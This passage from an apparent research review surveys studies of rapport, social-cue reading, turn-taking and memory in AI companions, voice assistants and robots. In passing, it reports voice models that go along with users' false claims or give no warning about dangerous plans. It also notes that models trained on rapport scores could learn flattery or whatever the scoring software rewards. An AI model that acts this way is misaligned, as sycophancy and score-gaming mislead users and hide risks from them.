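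The agent can also produce backchannels itself. *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) uses a benchmark that counts a model's backchannels and compares their timing with that of human listeners. A model could score well by producing backchannels at the right moments without following the story, much as the Rapport Agent nodded without understanding what the speaker said.

### Speaking up when something is wrong

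Peng and colleagues tested whether full-duplex models respond to what a user says and not only to when the user stops. They wrote 40 monologues and varied one sentence in each, so that the speaker made a neutral remark, asked the model a question, repeated a false claim, struggled for a word or announced something dangerous. They shortened the gaps between words so that the models had few pauses to use as cues.

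PersonaPlex, one of the more responsive models, spoke up within four seconds after 10% of neutral remarks, 7% of false claims, 16% of dangerous plans and 34% of direct questions. It did so 83% of the time when the speaker paused for a second and a half. Inviting the model beforehand to interrupt if the speaker said anything wrong made almost no difference.

The researchers then gave the models ten seconds of silence in which to reply. PersonaPlex nearly always spoke, but only 15% of its replies to false claims challenged or corrected them, and 7% of its replies to dangerous plans contained a warning. Moshi's figures were 14% and 4%. Many replies continued the topic, and some went along with the false claim. Peng and colleagues leave open whether the models fail to detect the problem or detect it but fail to respond to it. With either fault, a companion could sound attentive but give no warning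 when a user described taking a double dose of sleeping pills.

### Faces, and a robot's own mistakes

A camera adds facial expressions, gaze, head movements and posture. *The 2026 ACII Dyadic Conversations (DaiKon) Workshop & Challenge* (2026) describes a task in which research teams predict how rapport changes during a conversation from such signals, along with vocal warmth and the ways two people's behaviour aligns. The task sensibly does not assign a fixed meaning to any one expression. In a 2019 review, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues concluded that people often feel angry without scowling and often scowl for other reasons, such as concentration, so software that correctly detects a scowl can still be wrong about the feeling.

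Models may also miss a glance or a brief smile entirely, because it can fall between two video frames. Most models that take in images process about one frame a second, according to Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) in *Social Human Robot Embodied Conversation (SHREC) Dataset*.

Lee and colleagues tested whether 18 models could recognize when a robot had misread somebody. They used 403 videos of people talking to Jibo, a tabletop robot. Many of the videos were recorded in student dormitories and homes. Three trained assistants marked Jibo's social errors and successes, explained them, and suggested what it should have done instead. In one video, the user leaves the room and Jibo carries on with the face recognition.

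| Task | Even guessing | Best model | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social error, success or neither? | 33% | 32% | 57% |
| Social error or not? | 50% | 55% | 77% |
| Which robot response fits what the user did? | 20% | 69% | 87% |
| Why was this an error? | 20% | 55% | 63% |
| What should the robot have done? | 20% | 48% | 54% |

The models were nearly as good as a person at explaining and correcting an error once told there was one, but hardly better than chance at noticing it. A live agent gets no such hint, so it most needs to be able to notice errors itself. The last three tasks were also easier than they look, because the wrong options came from other conversations and a model could sometimes rule them out by topic.

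Adding images to the transcripts helped little. GPT-4o identified errors 50% of the time with or without them. The newest model tested was Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the results are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Even the person agreed with the original labels only 57% of the time on the hardest version of the detection task, which suggests that social errors are partly a matter of opinion.

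### Feeling close to a partner who read nothing

People can feel close to a partner who has not read them at all, as Kleinert and colleagues showed almost by accident. They first had students and the language model PaLM 2 answer a set of getting-to-know-you questions. They then asked 492 people the same questions and, after each answer, showed them one of the prepared answers as if a partner had just typed it. The partner's answers therefore could not depend on what the participant had written.

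After eight deeply personal questions, people who believed that their partner was human felt closer to them if PaLM 2 had written the answers (4.48 out of 9) than if a student had (3.85). After small talk, they felt closer if a student had written the answers (4.33 against 3.82), though that difference could be chance. The researchers attribute PaLM 2's advantage on the personal questions to self-disclosure, because its answers contained more words about the self, emotions and other people. But the study used only six sets of answers from PaLM 2 and six from students, and PaLM 2's personal details came from the lives of characters it had invented.

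A high score for closeness or for feeling heard may come from warm, personal writing that would suit almost any reader, so it is not evidence that the model has read the person it is talking to.

### The same words under another name

Whether people feel understood depends partly on who they think wrote the reply. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) had AI write every reply in nine studies with 6,282 people and varied only whether they attributed it to a person or to AI. People found the replies more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them, when they thought a person had written them. This advantage shrank if they suspected that the person had used AI.

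The difference came mainly from replies that emphasized sharing the reader's feelings and caring about them. This reaction is reasonable, because "my heart aches for you" is true only if the writer feels something, while a description such as "You sound torn between relief and guilt" can be accurate whoever writes it.

Believing that AI wrote a message usually lowers people's ratings of it only modestly. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated advice as less empathic and less reliable if they thought AI had written it, but just as easy to understand. The effect on empathy was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation. The stakes also seem to matter. In the experiments in *The illusion of empathy*, people judged AI messages more harshly when the occasion was a terminal illness than when it was a birth.

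Yin and colleagues separately varied who wrote each reply and who people were told had written it. AI-written replies made people feel more heard than human-written ones, but labelling a reply as AI-written reduced that feeling by about the same amount. A correctly labelled AI reply therefore made people feel about as heard as a correctly labelled human one. The AI label had a smaller negative effect on people who viewed AI favourably.

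Kleinert and colleagues also found that people felt closer to a partner they thought was a person (average closeness 4.17) than to one they thought was AI (3.72). The title of their article says that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human", which goes further than their data, because the label did not significantly change the AI's advantage over the students. People who knew that their partner was an AI still grew about one point closer to it during the conversation.

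In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants chose between a human reply and an AI reply, both truthfully labeled. *The AI Empathy Paradox*, a summary on Inzlicht's website, reports that they chose the human reply 57% to 62% of the time. Yet they rated the AI replies they chose higher, including for making them feel heard. Participants rated only the replies they had chosen, so they may have chosen AI when they were already open to it. In three of the four studies, they imagined themselves in a situation the researchers described and read a prewritten reply, while the fourth used their own experiences.

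Support can also calm people more when they think it comes from AI. In *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026), 600 people imagined arriving late for work and listened to a recording of a rude supervisor. They wrote about how this made them feel, then all heard the same recorded message of support. Those who thought it came from AI were less afraid of being judged than those who thought it came from a coworker (3.00 against 3.45 out of 5). They also reported less anxiety (3.19 against 3.73) and less stress (2.97 against 3.39). Results were similar in a second experiment, where the human was a stranger on a support hotline, and in a third, where people discussed their own bad experiences in live conversations.

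These results are consistent with the label penalty, because people expect a machine both to care less and to judge less than a person would. Its sympathy therefore counts for less, and its disapproval hurts less. Which effect matters more may depend on whether someone is mainly lonely or mainly ashamed. Raveendhran and Foulk found that AI support seems effective partly because it exceeds people's low expectations. In their pilot study, people rated AI's capacity for empathy at 2.69 out of 7 and that of humans at 6.41. The advantage of exceeding expectations should shrink as people get used to AI support.

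### Copying users or letting them create

A chatbot can also show attention through its style. People who get on well tend to use pronouns, articles and other small words in similar ways, so a chatbot that copies a user's word habits might seem more attuned. In *The Adaptation Paradox*, Brandt and Wang (2025) compared this mimicry with giving users a visible say in their companion's appearance.

In one study, 162 American adults chatted for ten minutes with a chatbot that ran on GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model. For about half of them, software analysed the user's last five messages before every reply and instructed the model to match the user's style, for example by being casual and friendly. For the others, the instruction was always to be helpful, friendly and moderately formal. Separately, participants described an avatar for an image model to draw, picked a ready-made animal avatar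 or saw no avatar.

In Brandt and Wang's experiment, people rated a chatbot with a fixed style as more adaptive than one that adapted its style to theirs (4.14 against 3.74 out of 5). They also found the fixed version more personal and more satisfying. Brandt and Wang suggest that the changes of tone made the adaptive version seem to have no stable character, which is plausible, but they did not test it. On average, the adaptive version matched users' style no better than the fixed one, though its match held up better as the conversation went on. Language models also tend to pick up a user's tone without instruction, so the fixed version may have been adapting too. The experiment is a good argument against changing a companion chatbot's manner at every turn, but not against adaptation in general.

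Rapport averaged 3.96 among people who had designed an avatar and 3.53 among those who had picked an animal from a gallery. Brandt and Wang conclude that creative control builds rapport. However, neither group differed significantly from people who had no avatar, so picking one may instead have reduced rapport. People who picked an avatar were also more likely to spend the conversation discussing the AI system itself.

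### Training models for rapport

Articulab's remedy for the social weaknesses of language models includes reinforcement learning, in which a model produces replies, a person or program scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The group wants models to perceive the state of the interaction, choose a strategy that balances rapport with the task, and carry it out in words and gestures. SARA had separate modules for these jobs, with rules and weights that its designers could inspect. With reinforcement learning, the behaviour a model learns depends heavily on how its replies are scored.

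*One Model, All Roles* (2026) trains a small language model using scores for whole conversations instead of single replies. The model plays every character in role-played social situations, with up to five turns each, and GPT-5 then scores each character on several criteria. This can reward a question whose benefit appears only three turns later, which scoring each reply separately would miss. But the model practises with copies of itself and GPT-5 does the scoring, so the training doesn't measure whether any real person feels rapport.

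*From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach small models to bargain. The share of messages containing phrases such as "final offer" rose from 3% to 23% in one bargaining game and from 2% to 43% in a simulated job interview, and the wording was generally courteous. This is a real social skill, but it serves the model's own side of the negotiation.

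Voice models show the same dependence on the score. Developers have used further training to improve how they handle pauses, turns, backchannels and interruptions. Peng and colleagues tested a version of PersonaPlex trained with reinforcement learning. It interrupted after only 1% of neutral remarks instead of 10%, but it also spoke up after only 2% of false claims.

Training a model to build rapport would require a way to score rapport. Users could rate each conversation, but ratings given on the spot also reward flattery. Software like that in the DaiKon challenge could score rapport continuously from voices and faces, but a model trained to raise that score would learn to do whatever the software scores highly, whether or not the user feels any rapport.

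## 2023–2026: reading social cues between other people

A companion chatbot usually talks to one person, but a voice assistant in a kitchen, a robot in a classroom or an agent in a meeting spends much of its time among people who are talking to each other. Whether they welcome a remark from it depends on their relationships with each other. For example, a robot that praises a pupil may embarrass him if his friends have just been teasing him for being the teacher's favourite.

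Suppose Anna and her brother Ben are washing up near an assistant that has a camera and a microphone. One of them sighs, and Ben says, "She never asks for help." The assistant has to work out who sighed, which is hard because a sigh contains no words and the person may have their back to the camera. If it was Anna, the assistant still has to work out who Ben is talking to. If he is looking at Anna, "she" must be somebody else, because he would call Anna "you". He probably means their mother, who is going into hospital tomorrow, and Anna is probably sighing with worry. If Ben has turned towards the assistant, "she" is more likely to be Anna, who has been scrubbing the same pan for ten minutes.

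If Anna and Ben are talking about their mother, the assistant should probably keep quiet, even though it has her appointment in its calendar. If Ben is teasing Anna, the assistant could reply, but siding with him might annoy her. A minute later Ben asks, "What time is it tomorrow?" Anna may be about to answer. If she only shrugs and Ben looks at the assistant, the question is now for the assistant, though nobody has said its name.

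Each step depends on the ones before it. An assistant that wrongly treats Ben's first remark as addressed to it will probably also misidentify who "she" is, and may offer Anna advice about a pan while she is worrying about her mother.

### Three-second videos and 350 models

*Modeling Dynamic Social Vision Highlights Gaps Between Deep Learning and Humans* (Garcia, McMahon and colleagues, Johns Hopkins University, 2025) compared AI models with people who watched others interact. The study used 250 three-second videos of everyday actions. At least ten people had rated each video on features such as how far apart the people in it were, whether they faced each other, communicated or acted together, and how pleasant and intense the scene was. Four other people had watched the videos in a brain scanner.

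The researchers ran each video through 348 image models and 8 video models and recorded the activity inside each network, rather than asking the models questions. They gave about 20 language models captions written by a group of 150 people instead, with at least five captions for each video. They then used 200 of the videos to fit a linear equation that predicted the human ratings from a model's internal activity, and tested it on the other 50. They predicted the brain responses in the same way.

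Image models best predicted the size of the scene, the distance between people and whether they faced each other. For every rating of actions, social interaction or emotion, the best model was a language model, although the researchers had tested far fewer of these. On average, language models clearly beat both kinds of vision model at predicting joint action and emotional intensity, but their average lead on communication could have been due to chance. Most language models still fell short of the level of agreement between people.

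The language models also had the advantage of captions written by people who had already interpreted the scene, as someone must to write "a woman comforts her friend". Garcia and colleagues had asked the captioners to describe "actions and interactions". Shuffling the words in the captions made no significant difference to most of the predictions, so these depended largely on which words appeared. "Anna comforts Ben" and "Ben comforts Anna" contain the same words, but an agent in the kitchen would need to know who was comforting whom.

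For brain responses, however, video models did best in the middle stages of a pathway that researchers associate with moving, social scenes, while language models did relatively poorly throughout the brain. Even the best models predicted responses in this pathway less well than in the pathway for recognizing objects and places, and no model matched both the ratings and the brain responses.

The study supports the conclusion that networks trained mainly to recognize objects and actions do not automatically learn to represent social scenes as people do. Popular Science's *AI still can't beat humans at reading social cues* overstates this result by presenting it as a sign that AI cannot "read the room". As the article notes, the researchers tested mostly open models, some several years old, and none of the latest from OpenAI or Anthropic. They did not test any system that can watch a video and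 answer questions about it in words. A network might also contain the relevant information in a form that a linear equation fitted to 200 videos cannot recover.

### What the vision models lacked

Much of the missing information was simple geometry. In *Simple 3D Pose Features Support Human and Machine Social Scene Understanding*, Qin and Isik (2025) used software to estimate the three-dimensional positions of 45 points on each person's body in the same videos. These positions beat 99% of the vision models at predicting whether people were facing each other, 98% at predicting physical interaction and 76% at predicting communication, though only the advantage on facing was statistically significant.

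Qin and Isik then reduced each person to six numbers, three for position and three for the direction the person faced. These 12 numbers per video predicted the ratings almost as well as the full set of body points, with an average loss in correlation of 0.03. A version without depth lost 0.29. Adding the 12 numbers to the vision models raised their average correlation with the human ratings by 0.29 for facing and 0.15 for communication.

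The result for facing is expected, since one of the inputs was the direction each person faced. Communication is a better test, and the gain there was smaller but still useful. Position and direction can also mislead, because Anna and Ben can talk with their backs to each other. Qin and Isik averaged each person's pose over the whole video, which removes nods and glances. They acknowledge that judging motives takes more than position and direction.

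Further training can also close much of the gap. In *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception* (Garcia and Isik, 2025), 245 people made nearly 50,000 choices, each time picking the odd one out of three videos. The researchers used these choices to train a video model, updating less than 2% of its parameters. On new videos, the model explained 16.5% of the variation in people's similarity judgments, up from 5.8% before the training. Because people's choices were inconsistent, even a perfect model would be expected to explain only about 21%.

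The training also helped with animations in which two plain shapes interacted. A simple classifier using the model's internal activity identified the type of interaction 81% of the time, up from 55% before the training and close to the rate at which people agree with each other. Garcia and Isik call this "zero-shot" transfer, which is a loose use of the term because they trained the classifier on 400 of the animations. But the video model had learned only from videos of people, so the improvement is good evidence that its skill extends beyond its training material. It also suggests that the original model already had much of the information it needed.

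### Who is speaking to whom

Du, He and colleagues (2026), in *MSIU-Bench*, published in November 2026, tested something much closer to the kitchen scene. Some of their clips come from cameras that people wore during everyday activities. Others show groups playing Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out who is lying. Twenty-one models that take in video answered 8,116 test questions. The main score averages 12 "core" tasks at three levels:

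1. who is speaking, and which person in the picture said a given line;
2. whom the speaker is addressing, whom a word such as "she" refers to, and whether the camera wearer is taking part;
3. how these roles change during the clip.

| Model | Level 1: who speaks | Level 2: to and about whom | Level 3: what changes | All core tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-4-Argon | 70.74% | 74.47% | 46.94% | 66.35% |
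| video-SALMONN 2 Pro 32B, the best open model | 54.46% | 52.48% | 22.66% | 45.69% |
| D-ORCA-8B | 47.84% | 41.69% | 17.08% | 37.59% |
| D-ORCA-8B after fine-tuning | 63.11% | 60.75% | 66.40% | 62.95% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 25.79% | 27.72% | 32.94% | 28.38% |
| Gemma-4-12B after fine-tuning | 56.20% | 54.64% | 70.74% | 59.19% |

Google's Gemini-4-Argon did far better than the other models before fine-tuning. It identified whom a pronoun referred to 81% of the time and matched a line to the right speaker 69% of the time. The kitchen assistant needs to do both, and if those errors were independent, the model would get both right in only 56% of cases.

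Argon did worst when the addressee changed. It identified 59% of the switches from the wearer's speech to speech addressed to the wearer, and 65% of the switches in the other direction. When other people did all the talking, it identified 25% of the shifts towards the wearer and 14% of the shifts away. A new addressee is harder to detect than a new voice because the change may show only in a glance or a turn of the head, which Argon could miss at one low-resolution frame per second.

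Argon also tended to answer that the wearer was taking part in an exchange when they were not. It did so in 101 of 150 such cases, and made the opposite mistake only 4% of the time. A kitchen assistant with the same bias would keep answering remarks that Ben had meant for Anna.

Du and colleagues report no human score, so it is unclear how far 66.35% is from human performance. Reviewers checked every labelled answer against its clip, which makes the answers credible but does not show how many a person would get right.

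### Does fine-tuning teach a general skill?

Du and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on 28,332 questions of the same kinds. The models' core scores rose by 25 to 31 percentage points, and the small D-ORCA model came within 3.4 points of Argon. These large gains are only weak evidence of a general skill.

Some answers are much more common than others, so a model can raise its accuracy by learning which answer is usually right. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by giving each possible answer equal weight. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a small model, gained 30.75 points in accuracy but only 2.60 in balanced accuracy. Gemma-4-12B gained almost the same amount in accuracy and 19.90 points in balanced accuracy, so it probably did learn something about the interactions. D-ORCA still trailed Argon by 16.57 points in balanced accuracy.

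The results on change are another reason to doubt that D-ORCA learned to follow a conversation. Its score on the core questions about change rose from 17% to 66%. Du and colleagues also asked yes-or-no questions about change, such as whether the speaker had turned from someone else to the wearer, and on these D-ORCA improved only from 60.5% to 61.8%. If it had learned to follow a conversation, it should have improved on both. D-ORCA also gained less than 6 points at matching lines to speakers, which everything else in the kitchen scene depends on.

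The test clips were new to the models but came from the same collections as the training clips, so the people and games in them may not have been new. A fairer test would use recordings from elsewhere, such as a family dinner or a school lesson. Garcia and Isik similarly changed the type of material when they switched from people to moving shapes.

### Relationships and feelings

A model that can tell who is talking to whom may still not know how they are related. *SIV-Bench* (Kong, Zu and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 2,792 clips from TikTok and YouTube that cover 14 kinds of relationship. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly answered 85% of questions about what was visible but only 54% of those about feelings, intentions, attitudes and relationships. Questions about relationships were often the hardest. Models mistook bosses and employees for colleagues, and coaches and players for teammates. They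 also relied too much on the setting, for example by assuming that people in a classroom were teacher and student.

On 200 questions that Kong and colleagues selected because models did badly on them, people scored 74.4% and the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 45.5%. Because of this selection, the gap is larger than usual.

A model can also detect a cue but misread it. *VIBE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and Goldwasser, 2025) describes a clip in which a tearful man smiles while his partner pats his leg. The model detected the smile but took it for joy. In the paper's test, models were shown a clip and chose between two interpretations of a cue that human annotators had confirmed was there. Two people averaged 92.5%, while the best model, GPT-4o-mini, scored 75.3%. When the wrong option was a misreading that an earlier model had produced, GPT-4o-mini chose it more than two thirds of the time. The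 results show how models fail, but they are weak evidence of how often the models of late 2026 do so, because all the models tested were small or are now old and the test uses clips that models had already got wrong.

### Rapport in a group

SARA estimated its rapport with one user. An agent among several people might also benefit from estimating how well they get on with each other. But in the four-person groups that Reverdy and colleagues studied, partners' ratings of their rapport hardly matched, so two people may not share a single level of rapport that an agent could detect.

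People reported more rapport with agreeable partners and less with conscientious ones. Personality did not significantly explain how they rated the group as a whole. About a quarter of the variation in the pair ratings was between groups, which suggests that the group a pair was in also mattered.

The researchers also analysed voices and movements in 16 of the groups. When two people's pitch rose and fell together, they tended to report less rapport, although theories of rapport treat coordination as one of its components. The sample is small, and the strength of the link depended on the rater's personality. Even so, an agent that treated matching pitch as a sign of rapport would have misjudged many of these pairs.

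### Storing relationships as a graph

An agent can avoid some of this guesswork by remembering what people tell it about each other. In *ARIS*, Datta, Ke and colleagues (2026) built such a system for Pepper, a humanoid robot. The system represents people and their relationships as a graph, in which each point is a person and each line between points is a relationship, such as friend or parent. For each person, it stores a name, a number linked to their face, and details such as their job and hobbies.

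When someone speaks, a language model checks whether the words describe a relationship. If Anna says "Ben is my brother", the model writes a database command that links their records, and the system creates a record for Ben if he doesn't have one. When Ben later introduces himself, the system counts how many letters would have to change to turn his name into each stored name. If it finds a match, it merges his new record with the one it created after Anna's remark. The system allows small spelling differences because speech recognition often gets names wrong, but this could also lead it to merge the records of an Anna and a Hanna.

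Datta and colleagues tested ARIS on 12 pairs of people. In each pair, one person told the robot about the other, who then talked to it. ARIS recognized 7 of the 12 second speakers, and 9 of the 12 said it knew about their partner when asked. With a simpler system without a graph, 4 of 12 felt the robot had identified them and 4 of 12 felt it could describe their partner. The graph may therefore not account for some of the credit people gave ARIS.

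People also rated ARIS as more intelligent than the simpler system (4.15 against 3.35 out of 5), more humanlike (3.98 against 2.65) and more likeable (4.35 against 3.93). However, unlike the simpler system, ARIS could also gesture, dance and comment on people's clothes. Datta and colleagues did not test ARIS without the graph, so they cannot tell how much the graph contributed.

The graph contains what people say about their relationships, not what an observer could see. The kitchen assistant could use it to find out that Anna and Ben are siblings and that they have a mother, which would help it work out who "she" is, but not that they had stopped speaking to each other an hour ago.

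### When to stay silent

Even an agent that understands the scene has to decide whether to speak. In *Duplex-MPE* (2026), a test of voice systems among several people, the assistant may respond only when someone speaks directly to it and asks something it can answer. It must stay silent when people talk to each other, think out loud or have already answered the question. The rule is polite, but to follow it the assistant must know whom people are addressing, which Argon often got wrong. The rule would also stop the assistant from correcting Anna if she told Ben the wrong time for the appointment.

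*When Should AI Chime In?* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that may speak without being asked. Groups of two to four people chatted by text about research or planned a trip or event. Afterwards, the participants wrote factual messages that would have helped the discussion, and each group member marked the best place for each message and the range of places they would accept. Fifteen models and a set of people who had not been in the chats then went through the conversations one turn at a time and decided when to post each message.

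| Who placed the message | At a participant's ideal turn | Within a participant's acceptable range | Too early for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, one turn at a time | 19.0% | 50.5% | 46.4% |
| Outside people, one turn at a time | 23.7% | 53.7% | 39.7% |
| Models, with the whole conversation | 57.8% | 92.7% | – |

The models could recognize a good moment in hindsight but usually did not wait for it. When they explained why they spoke, 93% of their justifications were about the message's relevance, and almost none were about whether a better moment might come. Performance varied widely between models, though, and the best one, Gemini 3.6 Flash, chose an ideal turn 32.8% of the time, more often than the outside people did.

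The task also makes early answers more likely, because the first "yes" is final. If the right moment is 20 turns away and a model has a 3% chance of wrongly speaking at each turn, it has a 46% chance of speaking too early (1 − 0.97²⁰). A real assistant faces the same problem, since it cannot take back an interruption.

The participants often disagreed with each other too. They all chose the same ideal turn for only 30% of the messages, though 77% had at least one place that everyone would accept. Only 44 of their 1,091 judgments rejected a message completely, so the study by Wang and colleagues is a much better measure of when an agent should speak than of whether it should speak at all. The messages were facts about topics such as prices and research, and a remark about a sister's sigh would probably be welcome far less often.

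Developers can train models to hold back, but the models may then say too little. *When2Speak* (2026) reports four fine-tuned models that wrongly interrupted less than 1% of the time but missed 74% to 79% of the turns when they should have spoken. *Jarvis* (Oh, Hiraki and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that struck a better balance in a narrower task. It follows a meeting alongside a shared document and speaks up about gaps and errors. It was correct on most of the problems it addressed, and it stayed silent 97% of the time when the group solved a problem itself. But the test conversations were synthetic, with planted errors, and checking a statement against a document is much easier than judging whether two people want company.

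### People who never agreed to take part

An agent that reads cues between people also collects information about people who did not choose to use it. If Anna told a robot running ARIS that her mother was a nurse who loved gardening, the system could create a record for the mother, connect it to Anna's and add those details, even if the mother had never met the robot. ARIS also assigns a new number to any face it does not recognize, which could include a visitor's. Datta and colleagues describe no step at which such people could agree or refuse.

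Researchers can deal with this in a laboratory because everyone present is a participant. People in the ARIS study consented before the session, and those in Wang and colleagues' chats agreed to the release of their conversations and could withdraw later. Homes, classrooms and shops have visitors, children and passers-by, and a notice on the door would not reach people who are mentioned but not present.

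Public videos raise a similar problem. Kong and colleagues removed clips that seemed too private and decided to share links instead of copies, so the links would stop working if a video was deleted. They also advise against using this kind of social inference where the stakes are high. These precautions are sensible, but none of them involves asking the people in the clips whether software may guess who their boss or partner is.

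Some cues don't need to be stored. An assistant could use Ben's glance to decide whether he was speaking to it and then discard the image. Relationships are harder because the assistant has to remember them for later conversations. It could ask Anna before saving anything about her mother, but Anna cannot consent on her mother's behalf. Knowing that the mother is going into hospital would most help the assistant to be tactful, but that may also be the fact she would least like it to keep.

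## 2023–2026: memory and continuity between conversations

FitTrack's writers scripted every reference Laura made to earlier conversations. A language model can produce such references without a script, but it retains nothing from one conversation to the next. It works only from the text the software gives it before each reply. For a companion to ask about yesterday's job interview, the software has to save something about the interview and include it in the text it gives the model today.

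### How a companion remembers

Memory systems usually save selected material from past conversations and retrieve only what seems relevant. Giving the model every conversation in full would become slow and expensive after a few months, and the model might miss the one line that mattered.

InteLLA, the voice agent in *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (Sumida, Saeki and colleagues, 2026), summarizes each conversation after it ends and adds the summary to the user's stored history. Before the next conversation, it uses the latest history to prepare a personal opening remark. At every turn, it also searches the earlier conversations for relevant passages and adds them to the model's instructions, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Such searches usually convert each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers.

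A memory store also needs rules for updating and forgetting. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) describe Lita, a companion they built for the workplace messaging service Slack. It could keep 100 facts about each user and 12 observations about the user's habits. Each observation started with a confidence of 0.3, which was designed to rise by 0.1 after a similar observation and fall by 0.15 after a contradictory one. When space ran out, the software was designed to discard the observation with the lowest confidence. Another system, MemoryBank, bases forgetting on a memory's age and importance, according to Guo and colleagues.

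An invented example follows one fact through three conversations. On Monday, Tom tells his AI companion that he can't go running because his dog, Biscuit, has cut a paw. Afterwards it saves two dated notes: Tom has a dog called Biscuit, and Biscuit's cut paw has stopped Tom from running.

The following week Tom writes, "Going for a run tonight, at last." He doesn't mention the dog, but the search finds the note about the paw because it is also about running. The model asks whether Biscuit is coming too. When Tom says the paw has healed, the software should mark the injury as over and keep the dog's name.

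Two months later, Tom complains that Biscuit has stolen his sandwich, and the search finds both notes. If the update worked, the model can joke about the dog by name, but if it failed, the model may ask about a paw that healed long ago. Tom sees only the reply, so he can't tell whether a mistake came from saving, searching or updating.

### Stored memory and perceived memory

Users can miss much of this, as a trial of Lita showed. Nine colleagues of Ikeda and Ishikawa used it for about a month, and the researchers then compared the users' ratings with the system's logs. The store of facts worked, keeping all 253 facts that the software wrote to it. The store of habits failed because the software judged whether two observations were similar by splitting them at the spaces and counting the words they shared. Japanese doesn't put spaces between words, so no observations ever matched.

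As a result, no observation's confidence increased, and the software discarded the oldest ones. It kept 106 of the 402 observations it wrote. It kept 12 of 61 for the heaviest user, who lost the most, and 10 of 15 for the lightest.

On average, the colleagues rated Lita's memory of past conversations at 67% of the scale's range and its understanding of their interests at 50%. The recall rating fits the logs, which showed that the store of facts worked. But nobody could have told from the middling rating for interests that the software had discarded three quarters of its observations. Users can notice when an agent forgets a name, but they have no way to notice the loss of an observation it never mentioned. Because the nine questionnaires were anonymous, Ikeda and Ishikawa could not match anyone's ratings to what Lita had kept about them. Still, the case is a good reason to measure perceived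 memory (how far users feel that the agent remembers and understands them) separately from what the agent has stored.

### Ten conversations with InteLLA

Sumida and colleagues measured perceived memory as a relationship developed. They asked 24 students with advanced English to talk from home to InteLLA, an agent running on OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini model, once a day for ten sessions of about five minutes each. After each session, the students answered ten questions on a seven-point scale, two each on familiarity, comfort with self-disclosure, perceived memory, conversation quality and enjoyment.

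Only comfort with self-disclosure rose reliably over the ten sessions, by 0.08 points per session. To find out what carried over from one day to the next, the researchers fitted a lagged model, which uses today's ratings to predict tomorrow's. For perceived memory (M) and comfort with self-disclosure (D), the equation is:

D(t+1) = α + βM(t) + ρD(t) + γs(t) + ε

In the model, a student's comfort after the next session depends on their own usual level (α), how well they felt the agent remembered them today (β), how comfortable they were today (ρ), how far into the study they were (γ), and chance (ε). Because each student has a separate α, the model compares students with themselves instead of comparing outgoing students with reserved ones. The equation includes today's comfort because a student who is comfortable today will probably be comfortable at the next session anyway.

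| Link | When | Coefficient | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation quality → enjoyment | Same session | 0.430 | <.001 |
| Perceived memory → enjoyment | Same session | 0.038 | .45 |
| Conversation quality → enjoyment | Next session | −0.032 | not significant |
| Perceived memory → comfort with self-disclosure | Next session | 0.165 | .001 |
| Conversation quality → comfort with self-disclosure | Next session | 0.170 | not significant |
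| Enjoyment → perceived memory | Next session | 0.343 | <.001 |
| Familiarity → perceived memory | Next session | 0.290 | .005 |
| Comfort with self-disclosure → perceived memory | Next session | 0.268 | .03 |

A good conversation made a session enjoyable, but it did not predict enjoyment the next day. Perceived memory had no clear link with enjoyment in the same session, but it predicted more comfort with self-disclosure in the next one (coefficient 0.165). Students who felt more comfortable in that next session also enjoyed it more (coefficient 0.497). The indirect effect of memory on later enjoyment, which is the product of these two coefficients, was 0.082 (95% interval 0.029 to 0.155), while the direct effect was almost zero (0.005).

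The interviews fit this account. One student said that InteLLA's memory of earlier sessions let their conversations build on them. Another lost interest in a relationship with InteLLA after it forgot the name of the student's cat and asked the same questions again. From then on, the student treated the sessions as speaking practice.

The contrast between memory and quality is less certain than it looks. Quality had a slightly larger coefficient than memory for comfort in the next session (0.170 against 0.165), but the estimate was less precise. The students also barely distinguished the two. A statistic that approaches 1 when two scales measure the same thing was 0.98 for perceived memory and conversation quality, though it was lower (0.75) for changes from one session to the next. One of the two memory questions was whether InteLLA "understands me", and a student might well base the answer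 on how the conversation had gone.

The evidence that memory raises enjoyment through comfort is also weak, because students rated comfort and enjoyment on the same form after the same session, and either could have raised the other. The ratings covered how comfortable students felt with self-disclosure, but the analysis did not test whether those who felt remembered went on to reveal more.

The largest limitation is that every student used the same memory system. Without a group whose agent forgot everything, the study can show only that ratings moved together in a small sample, not that adding memory to an agent deepens a relationship. Enjoyment, familiarity and comfort all predicted later perceived memory, so part of the feeling that an agent remembers may come from already liking it.

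### Crashes and surges

Relationships can also change suddenly. Sumida and colleagues call a fall in a rating a "crash" if the change since the previous session is more than one standard deviation below the average change, and define a "surge" in the same way for rises. They tried to predict these events from 351 measurements of the students' words, voices, gaze and head movements. One program used measurements from every session up to and including the one in which the event happened, while another used only the earlier sessions.

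The table gives scores for both. Each score is roughly the average share of a program's alarms that are correct, so a program that guessed would score about the event's frequency.

| Rating | Crashes: frequency | Detected | Forecast | Surges: frequency | Detected | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 17.3% | 15.4% | 23.7% | 16.8% | 21.9% | 15.9% |
| Comfort with self-disclosure | 8.9% | 7.3% | 19.6% | 15.8% | 19.7% | 16.5% |
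| Perceived memory | 11.9% | 12.6% | 11.9% | 14.4% | 20.0% | 16.9% |
| Conversation quality | 16.8% | 20.4% | 14.5% | 22.8% | 30.0% | 24.9% |
| Enjoyment | 10.4% | 13.6% | 11.6% | 13.9% | 18.5% | 17.1% |

Crash detection was barely better than guessing, with an average score of 13.9% against an average frequency of 13.1%. Surges were somewhat easier to detect (22.0% against 16.7%), though they scored higher than crashes partly because they were more common.

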